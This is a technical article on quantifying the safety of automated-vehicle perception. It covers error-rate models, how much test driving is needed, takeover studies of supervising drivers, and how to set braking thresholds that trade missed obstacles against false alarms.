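The formula multiplies two probabilities, which is correct only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. This is doubtful, because heavy rain, for example, can both hide the vehicle ahead and make its driver brake. An error can also create the dangerous situation. If the car fails to detect a slower vehicle 200 m ahead, it does not slow down, and a few seconds later it is too close.

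If errors and dangerous situations are dependent, the correct factor is the probability of a dangerous situation given an error. This probability is at most 1, so in the motorway example dependence can raise the crash rate at most fivefold. That limit applies only if engineers have measured the average error rate correctly.

A sensor's error rate in testing may not match its average rate in use, because error rates vary with conditions. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates the average by weighting the rate in each kind of weather by how often that weather occurs. Suppose it snows during 5% of driving time and a sensor makes errors a hundred times as often in snow. The average rate is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 100, or about six times the rate in other weather. A test fleet that never drove in snow would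 measure only about a sixth of the true average.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test for such conditions. It checks whether a group of detectors becomes confident enough about an object before the car gets within its stopping distance (25.55 m in the dry-road setting). Perception did well in many simulated tests but got worse in others, and a few drives with a real car confirmed this.

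### How long an error lasts

Oboril and colleagues treated every frame as a new situation, which they call a weakness because one long gap differs greatly in practice from many short ones with the same number of missed frames. In the lidar test, counting the three events instead of the 17 frames would lengthen the time between crashes from 25 minutes to 2.3 hours.

Berk and colleagues explain why long gaps are more common than they would be if errors were independent. A sensor that makes an error in one measurement cycle is likely to make another in the next, because the rain or low sun that caused it is still there. Suppose a sensor takes 20 measurements a second and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in each. If the errors were independent, the chance of eight in a row (0.4 seconds) would be 10⁻²⁴. If an error is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance is 0.001 × 0.9⁷, or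 about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Berk and colleagues therefore define separate rates for runs of at least one, two, three or more errors, so that engineers can use the rate for the shortest run that would endanger the car.

Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and the tracker drops the vehicle after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. The first nine misses are harmless if the detector finds the vehicle again in time, although each one lowers the detector's accuracy score.

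Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of gaps in detection by connecting Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and randomly removing objects from Apollo's list of detected objects. They varied the share of time an object was on the list and how long each gap lasted. The length of the gaps affected collisions more than the share of time did.

An automated car can crash after losing track of the vehicle ahead for less than half a second. In simulations by Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a car following another on a motorway crashed in 27.3% of runs when the lead vehicle disappeared from its object list for more than 0.4 seconds, and in none when perception worked normally. After such a gap, the car began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average, because the software treated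 the lead vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared.

A car travelling at 100 km/h that could first detect a stationary lorry at 150 m can miss it for about three seconds and still stop in time by braking at 6 m/s². The simulated emergency brake engaged when a collision was only 1.2 seconds away. A car closing on a slower vehicle at 10 m/s is then 12 m behind it and can avoid a crash by braking at 4.2 m/s². After a delay of 0.6 seconds, only 6 m remain and the car would have to brake at 8.3 m/s², more than the highest deceleration in the runs with normal perception (6.0 m/s²). The 27.3% therefore applies to a car that brakes late by design, and one that keeps a larger distance should tolerate longer periods of missed detections.

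### Human traffic data and imperfect planning

The factor of 0.199 is based on how people drive. About 87% of it comes from situations in which a car catches up with a slower vehicle that holds a constant speed. An automated car that slowed down earlier would spend less time in these situations. If it halved their contribution, the factor would fall to about 0.11, and the car could make nearly 9 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses an hour and still reach the target. But a more hesitant car might provoke other drivers to cut in front of it. Oboril and colleagues warn that automated cars may face more or fewer dangerous situations than human drivers. They also found that the distribution of speeds in highD kept changing as they added recordings, so even 150 hours did not adequately represent German motorway driving.

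The worked example leaves out lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, so its requirement of 5 × 10⁻⁶ does not apply to a robotaxi in a city, which needs its own probabilities.

The model also assumes that the car avoids every crash when perception is correct. Oboril and colleagues justify this by arguing that safety rules such as RSS can limit the effects of planning errors. Studies of other systems suggest that planning can be the bigger problem. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined four end-to-end learned planners on nuScenes recordings. In 71% to 85% of the cases where the planned path led to a collision, the planner had detected the object it would have hit. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculates that safety depends mostly on how often the driving policy fails. Making the policy fail a hundred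 or a thousand times as often after a perception error had little effect because perception errors were so rare. A car that meets the requirement for severe misses can therefore still crash too often because of planning errors.

### How much driving it takes to prove a rate

Engineers can also leave the model aside and count crashes. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of driving t hours without one is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the average time between crashes is at least 10⁶ hours, they need a test so long that a car at exactly that limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a crash. This gives

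t = −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁶ hours.

A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would take a little over ten years to complete the required 3 million hours, or 300 million kilometres at 100 km/h. If one crash occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours. Some engineers add a safety margin. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) doubles the requirement, so a target of about one failure in 140 million miles requires 844 million miles without a failure.

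Counting severe misses instead of crashes takes less driving, because misses are more frequent. Proving a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 600,000 hours without a severe miss, a fifth of the time needed to prove the crash rate directly. But engineers then need a reliable way to detect every severe miss, and the factor of 0.199 must be correct.

Berk and colleagues warn against reading "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that the system is safe enough. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems tested meet the target, and each of those has a 50% chance of passing, while each of the other 80 has a 5% chance. On average, ten good systems and four bad ones would pass, so nearly 30% of the approved systems would not be safe enough. Berk and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method, which combines the test result with an assumption made before the test about the error rate, and gives the probability that the system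 meets the target. With their assumption, a sensor would need to run for 1.92 × 10⁷ hours without a safety-relevant error before there was a 95% probability that its error rate was below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

ISO 21448 contains the same kind of calculation for automatic emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions, and a formula that assumes constant, independent rates converts this average into a required driving distance.

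Betschinske and colleagues report that the same method requires unfeasible amounts of test driving at higher levels of automation. A draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. If developers follow it, they will have no more evidence from the road when the driver no longer has to watch it, so they will need other evidence to make up the difference. Betschinske and colleagues examined published methods for reducing test driving and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them, and none could completely replace driving on real roads.

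*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cautions that growth models, which extrapolate from falling failure rates, cannot be trusted in advance and sometimes give seriously wrong predictions, especially for very reliable software. Hours driven before a software update also do not prove that the new version is equally safe.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

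Developers cannot drive millions of hours for each version, but they can run every version on the same recordings and give dangerous errors more weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) is an early proposal, dating from 2020. Its score takes into account an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection, because errors in detecting objects and lanes can interact, and identifies dangerous errors that precision and recall do not reveal. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) focuses on pedestrians and other unprotected people, whose movements are hard to predict.

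Kaul and colleagues express the danger of a miss as the hardest braking that it would require. For an object moving at constant speed, the necessary deceleration is

a = Δv²/(2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If a car approaches a stationary lorry at 100 km/h and misses it at 150 m, it needs to brake at 2.7 m/s², which they rate as moderate. If it still misses the lorry at 60 m, it needs 7.5 m/s², which falls into their most dangerous category. The score for the whole miss is the highest value reached while it lasts.

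The ranking of perception systems can depend on the score used. In a comparison on the nuScenes dataset, a system that combined lidar and camera produced about a tenth as many false alarms for cars as two lidar-only systems, but it missed more cars, and its misses added up to the highest braking demand of the three. However, all three used the same confidence threshold, and a different one might have changed the order.

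Liao and colleagues checked their score against simulated crashes. The score is higher when a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. Combined with a standard detection score, it had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP. They also trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving network, with more emphasis on the near side of objects. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell by almost 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though the standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%.

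These scores do not establish how well a detector must perform. Mori (2024), in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, argues that a requirement needs a threshold for acceptable performance as well as a metric. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors that deserve closer study, not to certify a car as safe. Even a score with a correlation of 0.925 only helps to rank detectors, because nobody can convert it into a rate of severe misses to compare with a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

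## The human driver as a check on perception

The limit of one severe miss in about 200,000 hours applies to a car with nobody watching the road. In a supervised system the driver can catch some misses, so the perception software can make more of them without causing more crashes. The number of additional misses it can make depends on how often drivers fail to step in. In experiments, some drivers fail to do so even while looking straight at the obstacle.

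### What a rescue takes

To avoid hitting a lorry that the car has failed to detect, the driver must be watching the road, notice that the car has not reacted, decide to step in, and brake or steer while there is still room. The second step does not exist in manual driving, where a person who sees the lorry simply brakes. A supervising driver who sees it has no reason to brake yet, because the car normally brakes by itself.

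A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake loses much of the time available to stop. Suppose the car usually brakes for stationary traffic at 3 m/s². From 100 km/h, it has to start braking 129 m before a stationary lorry, and until then a car that has missed the lorry behaves just like one that has detected it. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² has to start 64 m before the lorry. That leaves 65 m, or 2.3 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing down, decide to brake, and get a foot on the pedal. If the car usually brakes at 4.5 m/s², it starts later and the driver has only 0.8 seconds. A cautious driver will brake without waiting, and one who is too late to stop may still be able to steer around the lorry.

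Drivers brake partly in response to looming, which can be expressed as the closing speed divided by the distance. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, fitted a model to real takeovers in which doubling the looming doubles the braking at a given speed and distance. For the lorry, looming is 0.22 per second at 129 m and does not double until 64 m, so the cue becomes strong only when the driver has little time left to brake.

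A rescue fails if any step fails. If drivers complete each of the four steps 99% of the time, given that they completed the one before, they succeed in 96% of cases. To succeed in 99% of cases, they would have to complete each step about 99.75% of the time.

### Failures with and without a warning

A system that detects a problem can prompt the driver to take over. In the Level 3 simulator experiment in *Highly automated driving*, participants could read a text while the car drove, and had eight seconds to respond to a visual and spoken alert. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024), participants played Tetris, and failing to take over within seven seconds triggered an emergency stop. At 100 km/h a car covers 222 m in eight seconds, far more than the driver has in the lorry example.

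Even eight seconds may not be enough for everyone. Wang and Zhou cite earlier measurements in which takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Tests in real cars can also underestimate how long drivers need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes its own takeover times as short reference values because its drivers were young, experienced and highly attentive.

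A silent failure, such as the missed lorry, gives the driver no alert. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, also apply the term to cases in which the car plans a path into a hazard without asking the driver to take over. Some researchers reserve the term for a system that is not working as intended. If the manual says that the car cannot detect such objects, they call the miss a system limitation. Either way, the driver has to notice the danger without help.

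A Level 2 driver has a chance of catching a silent miss because the role requires watching the road. A Level 3 user might glance up in time, but safety analysts cannot count on it. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 system for a Level 3 one (mode confusion) offers no more protection against a silent miss than a passenger does.

### A factor for the driver

The crash-rate model can include the driver as a factor q, the probability that the driver fails to prevent a crash that a perception error would otherwise cause:

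λ = q(λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂).

In the German motorway example, 19.9% of severe misses would lead to a crash if nobody stepped in. A target of 10⁶ hours between crashes therefore permits 10⁻⁶/(0.199q) severe misses per hour. The last column of the table shows how often someone who drives for an hour a day would experience a severe miss at that rate.

| q | One severe miss permitted every | For one driver, once in |
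|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody watches) | 200,000 hours | 550 years |
| 0.5 | 100,000 hours | 275 years |
| 0.1 | 20,000 hours | 55 years |
| 0.01 | 2,000 hours | 5.5 years |

A driver who catches 99 of 100 dangerous misses thus allows the perception software to miss a hundred times as often without causing more crashes. These values of q are illustrative, and one as low as 0.01 would be very hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that q is no higher, researchers would have to surprise 299 drivers without a single crash. They can surprise each driver properly only once, because anyone who has experienced a failure will watch for the next.

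Using a single q for both types of error is also a simplification. When a false alarm makes the car brake hard, the driver has to realise that the road is clear and press the accelerator before the car behind hits it. Drivers probably succeed at this less often than at braking for a visible lorry.

At Level 3, q depends mainly on how many failures the system warns the user about. Suppose it gives timely warning of 90% of the failures that would otherwise cause a crash, and users fail to respond to 5% of these warnings. If nobody catches the other 10%, q is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.145. If users responded to every warning, q would fall only to 0.1. Better takeover requests therefore do little for a Level 3 system whose main weakness is failures it does not detect.

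### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. In two of these, 76 drivers supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself but was operated by a safety driver in the back seat. They followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, until it suddenly left the lane and revealed a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

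The researchers had told all of these drivers to supervise continuously and warned them that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers had received classroom training. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long also got reminders to watch the road.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, studied video of the same 76 drivers. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared when it was about three seconds, or 60 m, away. Stopping from 70 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 32 m, which left drivers about a second and a half to start braking and somewhat longer to steer. All but one driver kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The 55 who avoided the object all steered, and six of them also braked. Of the 21 who hit it, about half began to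 steer, a third never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%). Drivers who crashed differed most clearly from the others in their trust in the car. After the drive, 46 participants reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, including all 21 who had crashed. Drivers with high trust typically started steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who expect the car to act tolerate more looming before they act themselves. However, participants rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

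If q were 0.28 in general, the perception software could make only one severe miss in about 55,000 hours, rather than one in 2,000. But the 0.28 comes from 76 drivers in one difficult situation, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.39. The value of q may be lower for a lorry that stays in view for 300 m than for an object revealed at 60 m, because the driver has more time to react. It may be higher for ordinary owners, who supervise for years rather than for 30 minutes with researchers on board. The experiment is also evidence for supervision, because without a driver the car would have hit the object all 76 times.

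### Silent failures in the simulator

Wang, He and colleagues exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each on a simulated city route. The hazard was either visible from the start, such as roadworks, or hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. The published results cover 218 events rather than the 288 expected from six per driver. Drivers took over in 186 events and did nothing in the other 32 (15%).

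The true failure rate was probably higher, because any clear steering or braking before the collision counted as a success and the simulator then skipped the rest of the scene. Drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the collision on average. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 m in that time and needs 12 m to stop at 8 m/s². Many drivers who acted later than average might therefore still have crashed. All participants had also practised on one silent failure beforehand.

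*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 people's responses to hazards when driving manually and when supervising a hands-off system at 30 mph. Eye tracking showed that they mostly spotted hazards equally early in both modes. But when a pedestrian stepped out or an oncoming car turned across their path, they reacted between 0.6 and 1.05 seconds later with the automation on, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 8 to 14 m.

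These drivers knew that the system could not respond to any hazard, so they cannot have been waiting for the car to brake. One explanation for the delay is that people react more slowly when their hands and feet are off the controls. Another is that Lee and colleagues had asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait until a pedestrian stepped into the road.

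In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that fails to detect a motorcyclist. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a winding two-lane road with oncoming cars. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they had no pedals to use. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcycle and would hit it unless the driver corrected the steering.

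In half of these drives, the person and the automation steered together, both applying force to the wheel. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. When drivers shared the steering, they reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster and kept a time margin to the motorcycle that was 0.35 standard deviations larger. George and colleagues detected the moment of reaction differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time. They did not report how many drivers hit the motorcycle, so the experiment gives no value for q. It suggests that people correct a steering error sooner if they steer continuously. Drivers who reacted later also tended to report more control over the car, so feeling in control does not indicate that a driver is supervising well.

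### Complacency

Participants in all three simulator experiments knew that failures were likely and met several within an hour or two, whereas an owner whose car has driven without trouble for years has little reason to expect one. Automation complacency is the decline in monitoring that comes from relying on a system that usually works. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that long periods of passive monitoring make people less vigilant and slower to take over. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier 40-minute simulator test in which drivers became worse at telling hazards from harmless events, with a larger decline under Level 2 automation than in manual driving.

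Fewer failures also give drivers less practice at catching them. If the system has one severe miss every 2,000 hours, and a fifth of those misses would cause a crash, someone who drives for an hour a day would have to prevent a crash about once in 27 years, so few drivers would learn from experience what such a miss looks like.

This rise in q can cancel out improvements in perception. If engineers make severe misses ten times rarer and this raises q from 0.01 to 0.1, the crash rate stays the same. The effect is limited because q cannot exceed 1. If q starts at 0.01, making misses more than a hundred times rarer must reduce crashes, even if drivers stop watching altogether. The danger is therefore greatest for systems that are good enough to make drivers less attentive but still need them to supervise. No experiment so far has measured how quickly q rises as misses become rarer, so the tenfold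 increase is only an example.

### When the driver cannot see either

The driver is most useful as a check when the conditions that cause the camera to fail don't affect human eyes. Low sun or fog may impair both, which matters in NHTSA's investigation of Teslas in reduced visibility. The formula should therefore use the average value of q over dangerous misses rather than over driving time.

Suppose glare occurs during 2% of driving time but accounts for half of all severe misses, and drivers fail to step in after 50% of misses in glare and 1% of other misses. Averaged over driving time, q is about 0.02, which would permit one severe miss in 4,000 hours. Averaged over misses, q is 0.255, which permits only one in about 51,000 hours. Engineers who used the first figure would tolerate nearly 13 times as many severe misses as they should.

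Experiments on darkness give mixed results. Wang, He and colleagues found that the odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day. Lee and colleagues found that in the dark, people spotted a pedestrian approaching from the left about half a second later, but took no longer to react to hazards overall. The two experiments simulated different routes, and the one Lee and colleagues used had streetlights and hazards that were fairly easy to see. Neither experiment included fog or glare, or tested how a real camera performed in the same scenes.

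### Avride's trained operators

Companies that test robotaxis often put a trained operator in the driver's seat. Avride does so in Texas, where some of its cars carry Uber passengers. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving Avride's fleet of about 200 cars. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos in which the cars changed lanes into neighbouring vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, or struck objects partly blocking the lane. An operator was supervising during each crash. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

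Jones notes in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one crash report mentions an operator trying to intervene. Operators in the other crashes may have tried without anyone recording it. Avride told Carrier Management (2026) that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the crashes. An operator can do little when another driver turns into the robotaxi.

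In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 cars. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), reports 21 incidents and states that the cars could move sideways too suddenly for operators to prevent a collision. If a neighbouring vehicle is a metre away and the car drifts towards it at one metre per second, even an operator with both hands on the wheel has only a second to react. Avride attributes the problem to inaccurate manoeuvres that the system carried out with high confidence, which does not establish whether perception or planning was at fault. Updates completed in April restricted such manoeuvres. A later update warns the operator of an impending collision, so the system now alerts the operator to some failures that previously came without warning.

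The 16 crashes do not show how reliably the operators prevented crashes, because prevented crashes leave no crash reports. If operators had prevented another 1,584 crashes over the same period, q would be 0.01, but it would be 0.5 if they had prevented only 16. Avride reviewed its records of disengagements and near misses for the recall, but the filing does not include a count. Even with a full count, engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done without the operator, since operators also take over when the car would have avoided a crash by itself.

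### Takeovers on public roads

Drivers of ordinary cars do step in, often without a warning. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before each takeover to ten seconds after it. They identified 749 safety-critical events. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the logged data omitted the vehicle, registered it late or showed its motion incorrectly, although the vehicle was plainly visible in the video.

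These 97 events are probably the closest thing to a public record of drivers rescuing a car from perception errors. The recordings do not prove that perception was at fault, because the manufacturers' internal system data was not available. The collection also has the opposite bias to Avride's crash reports, because it includes only takeovers. Without cases in which the driver did nothing, it cannot be used to estimate q.

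Taking over does not end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, on average. A driver who manages to start braking before impact may therefore still be too late to avoid a crash.

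Tesla's figures also show better results for supervised driving. The company reports about 5.1 million miles between major collisions with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged, compared with about 0.7 million for a US benchmark, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The paper warns that such comparisons can be biased because the system may be used on easier roads, in better weather or by more attentive owners, and because the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers. The figures also measure the combined performance of the driver and the system. A system that rarely fails could produce the same result with an inattentive driver as a worse system with an excellent driver, but removing the driver would do much more harm in the second case.

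### What driver monitoring adds

Cars monitor their drivers in two main ways. Sensors in the steering wheel detect force on it, though a driver can hold or nudge the wheel without watching the road. Cameras track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder and may eventually switch the assistance off. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described this happening when they forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call. Another driver accidentally switched the system off while trying to show that their hands were on the wheel.

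Eye tracking measures attention more directly. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that hands-off drivers look less at the centre of the road and less often at places where danger may arise, and a camera can detect these changes. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept people's eyes on the road. An analysis of the half hour before the conflict found that about 70% of those who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Some had also been slow to respond to reminders. A car that detected these signs could slow down or end the assistance well before a failure, but it would also interrupt some drivers who would have coped.

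It is harder to tell whether a driver who is looking at an obstacle understands that the car will not brake for it. Avetisyan and colleagues trained a model to estimate drivers' awareness of the situation from eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and personal characteristics. Its estimates correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.78. But people who crash because they trust the car may well rate their awareness highly, so this correlation does not show that the model would identify them.

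Another approach is to display boxes around the objects the car has detected, so that drivers can notice when a pedestrian doesn't have one. In the experiment by Wang, He and colleagues, these boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness. Displaying the planned path, alone or with the boxes, raised trust in a system that was failing to detect hazards. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay actively in charge.

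At Level 3, monitoring has the narrower purpose of checking that the user can take over when asked. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* lists distraction, drowsiness, fatigue and strong emotions among the conditions that can impair a takeover. If a camera detects that the user is asleep, the system can sound an alarm or stop the car before a takeover is needed. This improves the response to failures that the system reports, but it doesn't help when the system misses something without noticing.

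## Missed objects and false alarms

A car would miss fewer lorries if its software reacted to weaker evidence, such as a faint shape in a washed-out image, but it would also brake more often for bridges, shadows and reflections. The right balance depends on whether a driver is there to respond when the software misses something.

### One detector, two kinds of error

A detector typically gives each possible obstacle a score, and the software acts only on scores above a threshold. Suppose the scores of real obstacles average 2, those of harmless things such as bridges and shadows average 0, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Three thresholds then give these error rates:

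| Threshold | Real obstacles missed | Harmless things reported as obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 50% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a detector that better separates real obstacles from harmless things. If real obstacles scored 4 on average, a detector with a threshold of 2 would miss 2.3% of them and report 2.3% of the harmless things.

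Harmless things are also far more common than obstacles. If a car passes 10,000 of them for every lorry that blocks its lane, then even at the strictest threshold in the table it brakes needlessly about 230 times per lorry and still misses half the lorries. Developers can raise the threshold further or make the car wait until it has detected the object in several images in a row, but waiting uses up distance the car may need for braking.

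### Why emergency brakes hold back

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too weakly or not at all. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV cites a study of crashes in several European countries in which AEB reduced rear-end collisions by 38%.

If AEB misses a lorry, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, but braking hard for a shadow creates a new danger, especially when another car is close behind. SWOV therefore distinguishes between warnings and braking. An occasional unnecessary warning does little harm because the driver stays in control, so a warning system should warn too often rather than too rarely. With braking, the danger of false alarms makes designers more likely to accept that the system will sometimes fail to brake when it should. Drivers may also switch off a system that often makes mistakes,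 and then it can't prevent crashes.

Drivers call needless automatic braking "phantom braking". In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Land Line's November 2026 article *NHTSA* reports that some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane, and describes the investigation as still active. Truckers have also reported false braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guard rails on a bend.

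One way to avoid false alarms is to brake late. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) simulates a simple AEB system with thresholds modelled on an early commercial system from 2009. The simulated system brakes moderately when a collision is less than 1.6 seconds away and fully at 0.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the car is 8.3 m from the obstacle when full braking begins. Without the earlier moderate braking, full braking at 8 m/s² would still leave an impact speed of about 28 km/h.

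### What counts as a false activation

To find out how often AEB brakes needlessly, engineers have to decide which activations count as needless. Suppose a car ahead slows to turn off, and AEB brakes although the lane would have been clear a moment later. Betschinske and Peters distinguish three meanings of a "required" intervention. The first requires the intervention to match what the driver expects, so this driver would probably call it false. The second requires the situation to have been dangerous enough, which depends on the measure of danger. The third requires that a collision would have been unavoidable without the intervention, so this activation was false.

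Engineers often leave it to people who review recordings to decide whether the braking was justified, and reviewers can disagree. A reviewer may also mistakenly approve automatic emergency braking for a non-existent object if the situation looks dangerous for another reason.

Betschinske and Peters replace this judgement with a rule based on the third meaning. They calculate where the car would have been along its actual path if it had kept the acceleration it had when AEB predicted the collision, and compare this with the recorded movement of the other road user. If the two would have collided, the activation counts as correct. The rule assumes an inattentive driver, even if the real driver was about to brake.

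Their simple AEB would have braked 358 times in drone recordings of ordinary traffic. The recordings were long enough to check the outcome of 250 of these events. None came from almost 36,000 km of motorway driving in highD, the dataset behind the motorway calculation above, while 169 came from 602 km at urban intersections. A low rate of needless braking on motorways is therefore a poor guide to the rate on city streets.

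The rule is designed to count some correct activations as false rather than overlook dangerous phantom braking. This is sensible for a safety test, but developers who tune AEB to minimise the number of activations counted as false may make it brake less readily than it should.

### The probability at which a car should brake

To calculate the effect of removing the driver, suppose the car can only brake hard or carry on. Let p be the probability that the object ahead is real, M the harm from a miss that nobody corrects, F the harm from a false alarm, and q the probability that no driver corrects a miss.

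Carrying on does harm only if the object is real and no driver steps in, so its expected cost is pqM. Braking does harm only if there is no object, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The car should brake if

(1 − p)F < pqM,

which gives

p > F/(F + qM).

The table shows the threshold when an uncorrected miss is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 100, F = 1). The third row uses the share of drivers who hit the object in the Volvo test-track experiments. The last column shows how many needless brakings are acceptable for each correct one at the threshold.

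| q | Brake if p exceeds | Needless brakings per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.28 | 0.03 | 28 |
| 1 (nobody watches) | 0.01 | 100 |

A car supervised by a very reliable driver should brake only if the object is more likely real than not, but a car with no supervising driver should brake once that probability reaches 1%. If a developer removes the driver but keeps the old threshold, the car will ignore objects it should brake for.

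The formula also helps explain why AEB waits. Four seconds before a car reaches a stopped lorry, almost any driver who is going to brake still has time, and q is low. If the driver has not reacted with one second left, they have probably not seen the lorry. By then q is much higher and the threshold lower, and the sensors have collected more data on whether the lorry is real. For the same reason, a car whose camera shows the driver looking at a phone should brake on weaker evidence.

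### Where the formula is too simple

Removing the driver can also raise F, because nobody can press the accelerator to end needless braking early. If F rises from 1 to 5, the threshold at q = 1 is about 0.05 instead of 0.01, still a tenth of the supervised value. The threshold would stay at 0.5 only if F rose to 100, which would make a needless braking event as bad as an uncorrected miss.

Researchers disagree about how serious false alarms are. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) treat non-existent objects as a problem of comfort and misses as a problem of safety. That is reasonable on an empty road, but sudden braking may cause a crash if a lorry is ten metres behind. A car that monitors the traffic behind it could give false alarms more weight when another vehicle is close.

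Slowing down gently is a third choice. Suppose it carries a penalty of 0.05 whether or not the object is real, and prevents 90% of the harm from a miss. Without a supervising driver, it is the best choice for any p between about 0.06% and 8.6%, and hard braking is best above that. A car that slows from 100 to 80 km/h needs over a third less distance to stop and gains time to take more images. However, a car that slows for every faint shape will annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it.

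Better sensing helps more than any choice of threshold. If p is nearly always close to 0 or 1, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.01 lead to almost the same decisions. Otherwise, a threshold of 0.01 requires the software to make the difficult distinction between a 1% chance of an obstacle and a 0.1% chance. Molloy and McDermid warn that confidence figures often lack a sound statistical basis, and this problem is therefore more serious for an unsupervised system.

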